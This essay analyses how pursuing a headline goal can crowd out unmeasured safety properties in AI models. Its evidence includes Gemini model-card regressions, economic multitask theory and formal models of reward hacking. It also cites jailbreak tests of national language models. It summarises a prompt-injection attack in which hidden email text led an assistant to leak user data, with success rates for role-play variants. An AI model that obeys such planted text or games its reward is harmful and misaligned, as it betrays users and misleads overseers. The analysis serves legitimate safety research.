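# When one headline goal crowds out unmeasured safety properties in AI model development

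## What it means for a goal to crowd out a safety property

Crowding out happens when a developer's pursuit of one prominent goal makes a model better at that goal but worse on some safety property, either because nobody measured the property or because the people who did had no power to act on the result. The developer organises the model's training and release around the goal, which might be fit with a national culture, coverage of many languages, approval from users, or rank on a benchmark (a standard test on which outsiders compare models). Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model that Google released in September 2026, raises this concern. It is better than the previous version at software engineering and office work, but in languages other than English it breaks Google's content rules more often, by 5.4 percentage points on the automated test in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).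 Google calls this a slight regression, which may well be right.

### How developers train, test and release a model

In pre-training, a developer trains a neural network on an enormous collection of documents and code until it predicts text well. The resulting language model has learned a great deal but has no consistent manner, and will continue a threat as fluently as a recipe. Further training turns it into an assistant. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of data, typically requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes two sources of reward: a reward model, which learns from people's choices between competing answers, and a "critic", a language model that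 grades answers against a written rubric. In both cases, training raises the reward, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what the developer wants.

Safety training uses the same methods on different examples. Google's staff collect adversarial prompts, which are requests designed to draw a harmful answer out of a model, then revise the bad responses and train the model on the revisions. They correct both responses that broke a rule and refusals of requests the model could have met harmlessly. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes similar aims: making the model refuse requests that may lead to foreseeable harm and stopping adversarial requests from getting around those refusals. Because the same network learns both to refuse requests and to follow instructions, a change that strengthens one behavior can unintentionally weaken the other.

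Testers measure how well the refusals hold by computing an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. Google's security team, for example, hid instructions in an email that an AI assistant was to summarise, and counted the attack as successful if the assistant then sent the user's private data to the attacker. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, hidden text that the team refined for persuasiveness worked in 68.0% of scenarios, text with random strings added worked in 67.2%, and text built on role-play and similar fictions worked in 98.4%.

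After training, a model usually goes through two more steps before its public release. The first is an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares their reactions. Careful teams add a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse while they improve another. Without one, the test mainly shows what users liked. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered its users, did well in such tests. The second step is a release review, in which people look at the results and decide whether to release the model. At Google, evaluators outside the development team run "assurance evaluations" on prompts that the developers never see, and the internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the results before release.

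### Definitions, and four things that resemble crowding out

A *headline goal* is the one objective by which a team, its managers and outsiders judge a model's success. An *unmeasured property* is a quality that matters but that no test in the development process tracks. Measuring a property does not by itself protect it, because failing a test does not always stop a release. A *blocking test* stops the release until someone fixes the fault or a named person grants an exception. A *non-binding measure* produces a result that people record but that cannot by itself stop the release. Gemini 3.8 Flash appears to have gone through both. Google DeepMind had required launch thresholds for child safety, and the model met them. The company gives no threshold for safety across languages. The violation rate on that measure rose, and the release went ahead.

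A *safety regression* is a worse result on a safety property than a named earlier model or base model had. Crowding out means that the property declined because effort, attention or training pressure went to the headline goal instead. A regression alone doesn't show this cause, since at least four other things are easily mistaken for crowding out.

Crowding out differs from an open trade-off, in which the people with authority over the release see the safety loss, weigh it against the gain, and accept it. They may choose badly, but a critic can dispute their reasons. Under crowding out, there are no reasons to dispute, because either no one weighed the loss or no one who weighed it had a say in the release.

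Omission is different again. It means that nobody ever did the safety work on the model, so there was nothing to lose.

A goal can crowd out a safety property simply because developers neglect that property, even if no one is trying to raise the safety score. This differs from gaming a test, where the safety score rises but the property it is meant to measure doesn't improve, perhaps because the training data resembled the test prompts. Google keeps its assurance prompts away from its developers to prevent this kind of gaming.

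Finally, a developer may loosen limits on purpose. i-SCOOP's *Gemini 3.8 Flash brings near-frontier reasoning to a workhorse model* explains that Google offers a variant called Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with more permissive cybersecurity safeguards and restricts it to trusted defenders. This variant discusses attacks more readily by design, not as a side effect.

Four questions sort most cases:

1. Did the property get worse against a named baseline?
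2. Did anyone measure it?
3. Could the measurement stop the release?
4. Did pursuit of the headline goal cause the loss?

In a clear case of crowding out, a safety property gets worse, the pursuit of the headline goal causes the decline, and the developer either doesn't measure the property or doesn't let the measurement affect its decisions. The cause is nearly always the hardest part to establish, because a developer changes many things between two models and seldom publishes a version with only one of them changed.

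### Gemini 2.5 Flash

In the spring of 2025 Google previewed Gemini 2.5 Flash, and press reports soon noted that by the company's own tests it was less safe than Gemini 2.0 Flash: 4.1% worse on text and 9.6% worse on text written in response to images. Both figures are genuine. They belong to the April preview, however, and the version that Google made generally available did worse, as the figures in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) show. (A model card is a short public document on a model's design, tests and limits.)

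| Automated test, change against Gemini 2.0 Flash | April preview | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Text: rule violations | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Images to text: rule violations | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Several languages: rule violations | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Tone of refusals (higher is better) | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe (higher is better) | +30.1 | +33.5 |

The units have caused confusion. Google DeepMind describes each score as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", which means percentage points, and the same kind of table in its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is labelled "pp". But the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, refers to "4.1% more unsafe text", which would be a relative increase. If 2.0 Flash broke the rules on 5 of every 100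 test prompts, a rise of 4.1 points would mean 82% more violations, but if it broke them on 40, the same rise would mean about 10% more. Google did not publish the starting rate, so outsiders cannot convert the change in points into a relative increase.

On the automated safety tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash, but on English text it did better than the older 1.5 Flash. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the violation rate for English text was 12.7 points lower for 2.0 Flash than for 1.5 Flash, and 8.2 points lower for 2.5 Flash than for 1.5 Flash. The 2.0 models were an unusually strict baseline. Google concedes that they refused a wide variety of harmless requests, and 2.0 Flash scored 13.2 points below 1.5 Flash on following instructions. On images, 2.5 Flash looks worse than both predecessors, but the technical report implies a gap of only 1.2 points to 2.0 Flash, compared with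 12.9 in the model card. Google revises these tests and warns against comparing results from one model card to another, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

Google also disputes how much the change means. Its reviewers read the flagged answers and found the losses overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious", concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative purposes such as historical fiction. But the test would wrongly flag harmless answers from the old model too, so false positives explain the rise only if the new model writes more of the kind of text that the test wrongly flags. That could easily be so for a model that refuses less. Two other results favour Google's reading. When Google used other Gemini models to attack its models automatically, the rate of dangerous content barely moved, from 25.2% for 2.0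 Flash to 26.9% for 2.5 Flash. On the assurance evaluations, which use hidden prompts, Google DeepMind reports "similar safety performance" to 2.0 Flash, though without figures.

In this case, someone measured the property and the company published the result, but publication can lag behind measurement. When Fortune (2025) asked about the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro that April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". A week later it had not appeared. Until such documentation comes out, outsiders can't tell whether the developer measured a loss in a safety property.

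It is less clear whether the measurement could have stopped the release. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assurance evaluations when it made the release decisions, and the 2.5 models also had to meet launch thresholds on child safety. But Google mentions no threshold for the automated scores in the table, so those scores were probably non-binding.

Google attributes the rise in text violations to its focus on instruction following, and says that a model more willing to engage with prompts its predecessors refused will sometimes score worse on automated safety tests. Consistent with this, instruction following rose another 3.4 points and text violations another 4.6 between the preview and the general release. But two snapshots are weak evidence, and the proper experiment, training the same model without the push on instruction following, is not public. Later models also suggest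 that the trade-off is not inevitable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports unjustified refusals 10.4 points lower than for 2.5 Flash and text violations 3.1 points lower. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports changes in the opposite direction from 2.5 Flash, with text violations 10.4 points lower than for Gemini 2.5 Pro and unjustified refusals 3.7 points higher.

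On balance, the case is closer to an open trade-off than to crowding out. Google tracked both sides, said which one it had favoured and why, had people read the flagged answers, and printed the regressions in red. However, according to the model card, the council reviewed the assurance results, which showed no decline, and there is no public record that anyone with authority weighed the 8.7 points against the 33.5 and judged the trade-off worthwhile. If nobody did, the trade-off was less open to the people who approved the release than to readers of the model card.

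### Two thought experiments

Suppose a university trains a model from scratch so that its country will have one that writes the national language well. A model like this, built by a domestic institution to serve the country's language and culture, is called a sovereign model. The university spends its budget on collecting text and does no safety training, and the finished model answers almost every adversarial prompt. The model is dangerous, and the headline goal may be the reason. But this is a case of omission under the definition, because no earlier version ever refused and so the model had no safety property to lose.

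The distinction between a loss and an omission matters because a developer needs different tests to catch them, even though the same managers with the same priorities might have produced either. Comparing a model with its previous version will reveal a loss but not an omission. Only a fixed standard, which the model must meet whatever came before it, can expose an omission. The university's case would be different if it started from another developer's model, which refused most such prompts, and fine-tuned it on national texts. If the resulting model answered them, there would be a baseline and a loss, and crowding out would become a possible explanation.

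The other experiment concerns capability. A developer makes a model much more competent and leaves its safety work exactly as it was, with the same staff, data and tests. The old model and the new one each answer 5 of every 100 harmful requests, but the new one's answers are better, so that each does four times the damage. With *n* harmful requests, a share *p* that gets an answer, and an average damage *d* per answer, the expected harm is

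*H* = *n* × *p* × *d*.

Here *n* and *p* are constant, but *d* has quadrupled, and so has the expected harm, *H*. Whether safety got worse depends on whether it is judged by refusal or by expected harm. A test of refusals measures only *p*, so it will show no regression.

The pursuit of capability clearly caused the extra harm, but this is crowding out only on a loose reading. Under the definition, effort or attention must go to the goal *instead* of to safety. Here none was diverted, because the task grew while the effort stayed the same. The case would meet the definition if a manager knew that the task had grown and still spent the new money on capability, though outsiders will rarely be able to establish what a manager knew.

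Greater capability can also raise *p*. The role-play attack on the email assistant succeeded in 82.2% of scenarios against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 98.4% against the more capable 2.0 Flash. *Gemini 2.5* attributes the rise to 2.0 Flash's greater skill with the kind of language the attack exploits. After Google added training against such attacks for the 2.5 models, the rate fell to 53.6% for Flash and 30.8% for Pro. Google still concludes that greater capability limits its defences, because the other two attacks succeeded more often against Pro than against Flash. The evidence for that conclusion is mixed, since the role-play attack succeeded more often against Flash. Both 2.5 models leaked less under the role-play attack than the less capable 2.0 Flash had, after Google added safety work that the thought experiment leaves out.

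## Why effort moves to what is measured

Google attributed the rise in rule violations to its focus on instruction following. This fits a pattern that economists described decades ago in schools and factories. When people have several duties but are rewarded for only some, they shift effort toward those, even if they do not want to neglect the others. The theory shows when to expect this and how large the loss may be. It also identifies conditions under which the other duties do not suffer, some of which could hold for AI developers.

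### One agent, several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to do several tasks, and the agent chooses how much effort to give each. The principal can't observe effort directly, so it pays a fixed sum plus a bonus based on imperfect signals of effort. Some tasks give no usable signal. In the paper's main example, a teacher should teach both basic skills, which standardised tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which the tests miss. A bonus for test scores makes the teacher work harder on basic skills. It also means the teacher gives up part of the bonus by spending time on anything else.

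How large should the bonus be? Let *V*₁ be the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and *V*₂ the same for the unmeasured task. Let *d* be the amount of effort that the agent withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If the signal is perfectly accurate, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

*V*₁ − *d* × *V*₂.

Suppose effort on either task is worth 1. If the tasks do not compete, *d* is 0 and the bonus should be 1, the full value of the work. If each extra hour on test preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, the bonus should be one half. If it displaces a whole hour, the bonus should be zero, even though the principal can measure test preparation perfectly. If work on one task makes the other easier, *d* is negative and the bonus should be more than 1. When the agent dislikes risk, noise in the signal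 lowers the best bonus further.

The principal can't reward work that no signal measures, and can only encourage it by reducing what the agent gives up to do it. The best contract may therefore weaken the reward on the measurable task. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the extreme case of a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is attentive and careful, and without some care the job is worthless. If both kinds of attention tire the contractor equally, even a small bonus for punctuality draws all of the contractor's attention to punctuality, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed sum. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and, up to that point, don't mind how they divide it. They will therefore divide it as the principal wishes, unless a bonus gives them a reason to favor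 one task.

Another remedy is to divide the work differently. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two employees, one should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should get the rest, with weak incentives. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes how this line of work expanded from pay alone to the many non-financial instruments that firms use. Some tasks, however, can't be split between employees. For example, a factory worker on piece rates can always trade care for speed. An AI developer can give safety work to a separate team, but a single network has to learn both refusal and instruction following.

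The economist George Baker studied a related problem, in which a measure tracks an agent's contribution well only in some circumstances. The agent then works hard when effort raises the measure, which may not be when the work is worth most, and the employer again does better with a weaker incentive. Thumbs-up ratings for a chatbot plausibly have this defect, since they are a decent proxy for helpfulness only when users can judge the answer.

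People often put all of this under Goodhart's law, which Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives in its usual form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The law describes a measure becoming unreliable. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* illustrates it with French officials in Hanoi who, in 1902, paid a reward for every dead rat. A rat bred for the reward would earn as much as one caught in a sewer, so a count of dead rats is a bad guide to the number at large. Crowding out can happen even when the measure remains accurate. Students' test scores, for example, may reflect a real improvement in basic skills while higher-order thinking declines. A developer can therefore confirm that its headline results are accurate and still not know whether unmeasured safety properties declined as a result of pursuing them.

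### From employees to AI systems

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the model to AI. It compares a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, to an employment contract, and argues that both are inevitably incomplete. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Even when designers know that a task has several parts, they may be able to reward only some of them. For a self-driving car, it is easy to reward a fast trip without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. The paper concludes that the designer may have to reward speed less than is technically possible, or leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

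Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the analogy into a formal model. The quality of an AI system's work has several properties, and each has a true weight *w*, which is how much the designer cares about it. The evaluation covers only some of these properties and gives each one it covers a reward weight *r*. A share λ of the system's behaviour follows the evaluation, and the remaining share, 1 − λ, follows the true weights, which the system has to that extent internalised. The system behaves as if it gave each property this weight:

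- evaluated property: λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*
- unevaluated property: (1 − λ)*w*

It then divides a fixed budget of effort among the properties to get the highest weighted total. More effort always improves a property, but each further unit improves it less.

Their Proposition 1 compares the result with the ideal division of effort, which the true weights alone would produce. If λ is above zero and the evaluation misses something, total value is always lower than in the ideal, and no unevaluated property gets more effort than it would there. Each unevaluated property gets strictly less if every property receives some effort in both cases.

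The proof uses the ratio of each property's weight in practice to its true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for every unevaluated property and higher for every evaluated one. If an unevaluated property got at least its ideal amount of effort, every evaluated property would therefore get more than its ideal amount, and no property would get less. The total would exceed the budget, so every unevaluated property must get less than its ideal amount.

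The agent in this model is an AI system, and its effort is the computation it spends on a task. The formulas also apply to a development team, which is a separate agent with a budget of staff hours and computing time. For a team, managers' approval replaces the reward signal. The model was originally used for people at work, and most cases in which a headline goal might crowd out safety involve both a team and an AI system.

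Wang and Huang present the result as a structural fact about AI training that no choice of method can remove. The proof is sound, but much of the conclusion is built into the assumptions, especially the assumption that effort on one property does nothing for another. They report no experiments and list them as future work.

### A worked example

Suppose 10 units of effort are available for two properties, a headline property and safety, each with a true weight of 1. The quality of each is the square root of the effort it gets. The ideal division is 5 and 5, which gives each a quality of √5, or about 2.24.

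If λ is 0.8 and only the headline property is rewarded, with *r* = 1, the headline property has an effective weight of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and safety has 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Because quality is the square root of effort, effort divides in proportion to the squares of the weights, or 1 to 0.04. The headline property gets about 9.6 units and safety about 0.4. Headline quality rises to 3.10 and safety falls to 0.62. The first row of the table gives the changes from the ideal, and each other row shows the result of altering one thing about this case.

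| Case | Effort: headline / safety | Headline quality | Safety quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the headline property earns a reward | 9.6 / 0.4 | +38.7% | −72.3% | −16.8% |
| Safety earns a small reward too (*r* = 0.1) | 9.3 / 0.7 | +36.2% | −61.9% | −12.8% |
| The headline reward is weaker (*r* = 0.25) | 8.0 / 2.0 | +26.5% | −36.8% | −5.1% |
| Evaluation drives less of the behaviour (λ = 0.2) | 6.1 / 3.9 | +10.4% | −11.7% | −0.6% |
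| Safety quality has to reach 2 | 6.0 / 4.0 | +9.5% | −10.6% | −0.5% |

Total value falls much less than safety does, because the headline gain offsets most of the safety loss. Someone who looks only at the headline property sees a 39% improvement.

Wang and Huang mistakenly state that an evaluated property gets too much effort only if its reward weight exceeds its true weight. In this example the two weights are equal, and the headline property still gets almost twice its ideal share. With a fixed budget, the split of effort depends on how much the evaluation overweights or underweights each property relative to the others.

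Proposition 1 compares a system with an ideal, not with its predecessor, so it also does not predict a safety regression. A regression requires something to change between versions. Suppose an earlier version had the same budget and rewards but a λ of 0.5. Safety would have got 2 units of effort, for a quality of 1.41. When λ rises to 0.8, quality drops by more than half, to 0.62. To avoid any drop, the developer would have to raise the budget from 10 to 52. So a company that spends more on every release can make each one safer or less safe than the last, depending on whether the budget grows enough to offset the increasing pressure toward the headline goal.

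### What happens to an attribute that the goal omits

The agent in the worked example gives safety some weight, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers an optimiser that gives it none. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the optimiser pursues a proxy that depends on only some of them. Theorem 1 states that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value in that state.

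The theorem has three main conditions. Resources must be limited, so that increasing any attribute uses some of them. The proxy must rise continuously with each attribute it includes. And the optimiser must continue until the proxy is as high as possible. Under these conditions, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the proxy further by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an included one. Setting λ to 1 in the worked example gives the same outcome. All ten units go to the headline property, safety quality is zero, and total value is 29% below the ideal.

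Driving an attribute to its minimum is sometimes the best choice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the result "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives an example. Suppose true value is *x* + 2*y*, *x* and *y* can total at most 5, and the proxy counts only *y*. The best plan is to put everything into *y*, so optimizing the proxy does no damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a second theorem, which gives conditions under which true value falls arbitrarily far. Neth objects that the theorem needs an omitted attribute that can get bad enough, and that in many cases the attribute will reach a floor first.

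Neth proposes a more useful condition. Suppose that an attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Then fully optimizing the proxy must leave people worse off than when they started. This condition seems to fit safety in a widely used chatbot reasonably well, since few people would trade today's models for a more capable one that helped with every harmful request.

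All of these results concern the end of the process, and a developer can stop before then. Suppose that in the worked example a team starts with 1 unit of effort on the headline property and 9 on safety. As effort shifts to the headline property, total value rises from 4.00 to 4.47 at the even split, then falls back to 4.00 when 9 units are on the headline property and 1 is on safety. Stopping early would work well if the team knew where the peak was, but it can't tell from the headline results, because headline quality rises both before and after the peak.

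The other option is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep gaining by regularly replacing the proxy with one that covers the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they use. This requires an optimiser that doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If it might waste resources, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. They also show that if the optimiser holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, though they concede that this is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

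Each new release gives a developer a natural occasion to update the proxy. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person sees the full state of the world before each update, including the attributes that the proxy leaves out. A developer doesn't have this information about a property it has never tested, so updating can help when a team has given its safety results too little weight, but not when it has no results.

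### Does effort really compete?

Wang and Huang simplify by assuming a fixed effort budget. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent chooses how much to work in total, and tasks compete because attention to one makes attention to the others harder. If total effort were fixed, the principal could remove the headline reward without losing any effort and get the ideal split of 5 and 5. But when the agent can choose total effort, removing the reward might reduce it, so a weaker reward is often better than none.

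A developer can also hire people and buy computers, but with the rewards in the worked example, safety gets only one twenty-sixth of any extra effort. Total effort would have to grow from 10 to 130 before safety got as much as an even split of the original 10 would have given it. In the last weeks before a release date, money also can't buy many more hours from the few people who know the model well.

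Wang and Huang argue that when an AI system can combine tools, such as a web browser and an email account, the number of properties worth checking grows with the number of pairs of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of properties it covers shrinks toward zero. This assumes that a fixed fraction of pairs needs its own checks and that one test can't cover many pairs cheaply, so the argument is better evidence of pressure on coverage than of an actual decline.

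The assumption that work on the headline goal does nothing for safety most needs testing. If each unit of effort on the headline property instead does as much for safety as a quarter of a unit aimed at safety directly, rewarding only the headline property leaves safety 24% below its ideal level, compared with 72% with no spillover. If the spillover is half a unit, the distortion disappears, because the best plan is to put all the effort into the headline property, which the agent already does. Wang and Huang's claim that such links weaken the distortion but do not eliminate it is therefore true in the first case but not the second.

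Spillovers of this kind are plausible in language models. A model that understands requests better might be better at distinguishing a novelist researching a poisoning from someone planning one. But spillovers can also reduce safety. Greater skill with language made Gemini 2.0 Flash easier to fool with role-play, according to Google, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In these cases safety declines even if nobody moves effort away from it, so the multitask model understates the problem. Researchers have to test whether a spillover helps or harms safety, and the result may differ between safety properties.

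### What professional norms change

In the multitask model, teachers teach some higher-order thinking without any bonus for it, and a bonus on test scores can displace this effort. The model therefore doesn't assume that people are lazy or indifferent. The more committed people are to a task, the less a reward for something else distorts their work. In Wang and Huang's terms, professional norms lower λ. In the worked example, lowering λ from 0.8 to 0.2 shrinks the safety loss from 72% to 12%, the largest improvement from any incentive change in the table.

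Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why people have this protection and AI systems may not. They imagine hiring someone to carry boxes across a room, under a contract that pays per box and mentions nothing else. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing a good reputation or feeling ashamed. The worker therefore treats care as an implied term of the contract. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will ignore the vase. Today's language models, unlike this robot, have learned a great deal about human norms from their training text, but they could still act as it does if those norms don't influence their behaviour.

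Norms protect safety better inside a team than inside a training run, but even there they motivate people to act on information and do little to produce it. An engineer who cares about safety will fix a fault she sees, perhaps even when doing so hurts her standing, but she can't fix one that no test has revealed. Evidence from real organisations is needed to judge how strongly norms hold when managers want something else.

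### Measured but still neglected

Measuring every property isn't enough to solve the problem. In Wang and Huang's formula, an evaluated property still loses effort if its reward is small relative to its importance and other properties get more generous rewards. Suppose the developer in the worked example adds a safety test and gives it a reward weight of 0.1, a tenth of the headline weight. Safety improves from 72% below the ideal to 62% below, so most of the loss remains even though the company can truthfully report that it tests for safety and rewards good results.

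The weight on a non-binding measure, *r*, is often close to zero because nobody's bonus, promotion or release date depends on the result. The automated safety scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash may be an example. Publishing the result can raise *r* somewhat if the company expects criticism.

The same thing can happen inside a reward model. A single score can reflect accuracy, tone and safety together. Wang and Huang maintain that a reward model with a single output score controls only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated it is, but this does not follow from their own formula, in which the values of *r* are weights that add up to a single score. The effect on training depends on how much each quality changes the score. If an unsafe answer loses a tenth of a point and a charming one gains a whole point, training will favour charm, although the reward model scores both.

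*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that an optimiser can produce a terrible outcome even when its objective includes every attribute people care about and differs from theirs only in how it trades one against another. If people would regard as terrible even one state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some set of trade-offs will lead the optimiser to that state. In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant with accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Its objective rewards both, but may give meals so much weight that the system serves as many as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely. The theorem shows that such an objective exists but, as the paper acknowledges, not that training is likely to produce one.

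One response is to raise the reward for safety until it matches the headline reward. In the worked example this restores the ideal exactly, but the developer has to know how much safety is worth relative to the headline goal. A minimum standard works without such precise knowledge. If the release can't go ahead until safety quality reaches 2, the team has to spend 4 units of effort on it, and total value ends up within 1% of the ideal, even though the other incentives still favour the headline goal. The standard can be imperfect, but it has to be high enough to change what the team does. The test also has to track the safety property itself, because the team has a reason to work on whatever the test detects.

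## Cultural fit as the goal: national language models

If a prominent goal draws effort away from safety, the effect should show in sovereign models, whose purpose is to fit one country's language and culture. The term has no agreed definition. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed policy reports, industry memos and interviews and identified three defining features. A domestic institution develops the model, usually in line with a national AI plan or with public money. It gathers or selects training data to reflect the country's languages, culture and values. It also presents the model as a national alternative to the dominant, mainly English-language ones. The worry behind these projects is reasonable, since English makes up roughly 92 to 95% of the training data of two American models, GPT-3 and Llama 3.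 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that such projects need, told a government summit in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture".

Both states and companies fund national language models. India's government funds BharatGen, a project to train models on Indian data. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, has backed Swedish language models since 2019, according to Sahlgren's timeline in *Large Language Models (in Sweden, the Nordics and Europe)*. In South Korea and Thailand, large private companies such as Naver, LG and SCBX have led the work. All of these projects promise cultural fit, which a sponsor can check with an exam in the national language, but the sponsor has to ask for a different test to find out whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

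### What the models know about their own countries

Chae and colleagues tested ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. They count eight as sovereign and use two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama3-8B, as the baseline. Their exam has 787 multiple-choice questions, with 100 to 227 in each language, mostly from naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. One Korean question asks which of four days was not among the main holidays of the Joseon dynasty.

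A sovereign model came first only in Chinese, where Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 85.3% against 81.7% for GPT-4o. In Korean, Naver's HyperClovaX scored 71.7%, well ahead of the other foreign models but far behind GPT-4o's 87.6%. The ten models averaged 77.3% in their home language and 65.0% in the other five, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.108).

Two of the models were built on Llama 3: Typhoon-Llama3-8B, from SCBX, and Nordic-Llama3-8B, from AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI. Comparing them with Llama3-8B keeps the network's size and design constant, so it is the closest the study comes to showing what the national training changed. Fifteen native speakers, two or three from each country, also rated the models' answers to questions about local customs, such as how to behave as a guest in a Thai home. They scored the answers from 1 to 5 without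 knowing which model had written them.

| Test | National model | Llama3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai exam | 45.8% (Typhoon) | 47.1% | 72.7% |
| Thai answers: fluency | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Thai answers: cultural fit | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Norwegian exam | 61.4% (Nordic) | 62.4% | 95.1% |
| Norwegian answers: fluency | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Norwegian answers: cultural fit | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

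The exam gaps between the national models and Llama3-8B are tiny, about three questions in Thai and one in Norwegian, so the exams show no measurable gain in knowledge from national training. This is disappointing for Typhoon, because the Thai questions came from an exam collection that its own developers had published. But raters found a benefit that the exams did not measure: Typhoon's Thai was much more fluent than Llama3-8B's, both here and when the models continued a passage from a well-known Thai novel. Only two Thai speakers gave these scores, but a rise from 1 to 3 is hard to dismiss.

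The Nordic model did worse than Llama3-8B on both Norwegian raters' tasks. However, Norwegian may not be the fairest test. AI Sweden's *Models & Resources* cites the model's high place in a ranking of Swedish models, and Chae and colleagues did not test Swedish.

### The same models under attack

For the safety test, Chae and colleagues wrote ten harmful requests, two on each of five topics: crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They put each request into 75 templates from GPTFuzzer, a tool for jailbreaking (getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse), which gave 750 outputs per model. They also tried the ten requests without templates. They report no jailbreak results for GPT-4o or HyperClovaX.

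| Model | Developer | Plain requests answered (of 10) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Meta, US | 0 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba, China | 0 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX, Thailand | 1 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG, South Korea | 1 | 36.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden | 5 | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral, France | 2 | 73.6% |
| Llama3-70B | Meta, US | 1 | 14.5% |
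| Mistral-123B | Mistral, France | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba, China | 0 | 61.5% |

Chae and colleagues describe the Thai and Nordic models as roughly two to three times as vulnerable as Llama3-8B, but their counts show 2.2 times for the Thai model, Typhoon, and 4.5 times for the Nordic model.

The 750 outputs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from ten requests and one method of attack. A template that works on a model once will probably work again. Two of the requests are for essays defending colonialism and historical slavery, which a teacher might set as a debating exercise. But the Nordic model also answered at least three of the other eight requests when they were not disguised.

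Chae and colleagues argue that national projects put culture first and so underestimated safety. They support this by comparing Llama3-8B with models from companies with mainly domestic reach, for which they report attack success rates of 32.2% to 73.6%. But the models at the two ends of that range come from Alibaba and Mistral, which have users around the world and for which cultural fit is at most one goal among several. The remaining models, Typhoon, Exaone and the Nordic model, all had at least twice the rate of Llama3-8B. However, Llama 3 was the only non-sovereign family in the jailbreak test, and every other model did much worse, so Llama 3 may simply have been unusually good at resisting the test's jailbreak templates.

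They also note that Typhoon and AI Sweden documented no safety measures, while Mistral, Alibaba, Naver and LG published technical reports that address safety. If neglect explained the results, the developers with documented safety work should have done better. But Mistral's Ministral-8B did worst, and Typhoon did slightly better than LG's Exaone.

### Lost refusals and missing refusals

Meta released Llama 3 as a base model, with pre-training only, and as Llama 3 Instruct, which also had instruction and safety training. Chae and colleagues used Instruct as their baseline, so their comparison shows a loss of safety only if the national models started from the Instruct version.

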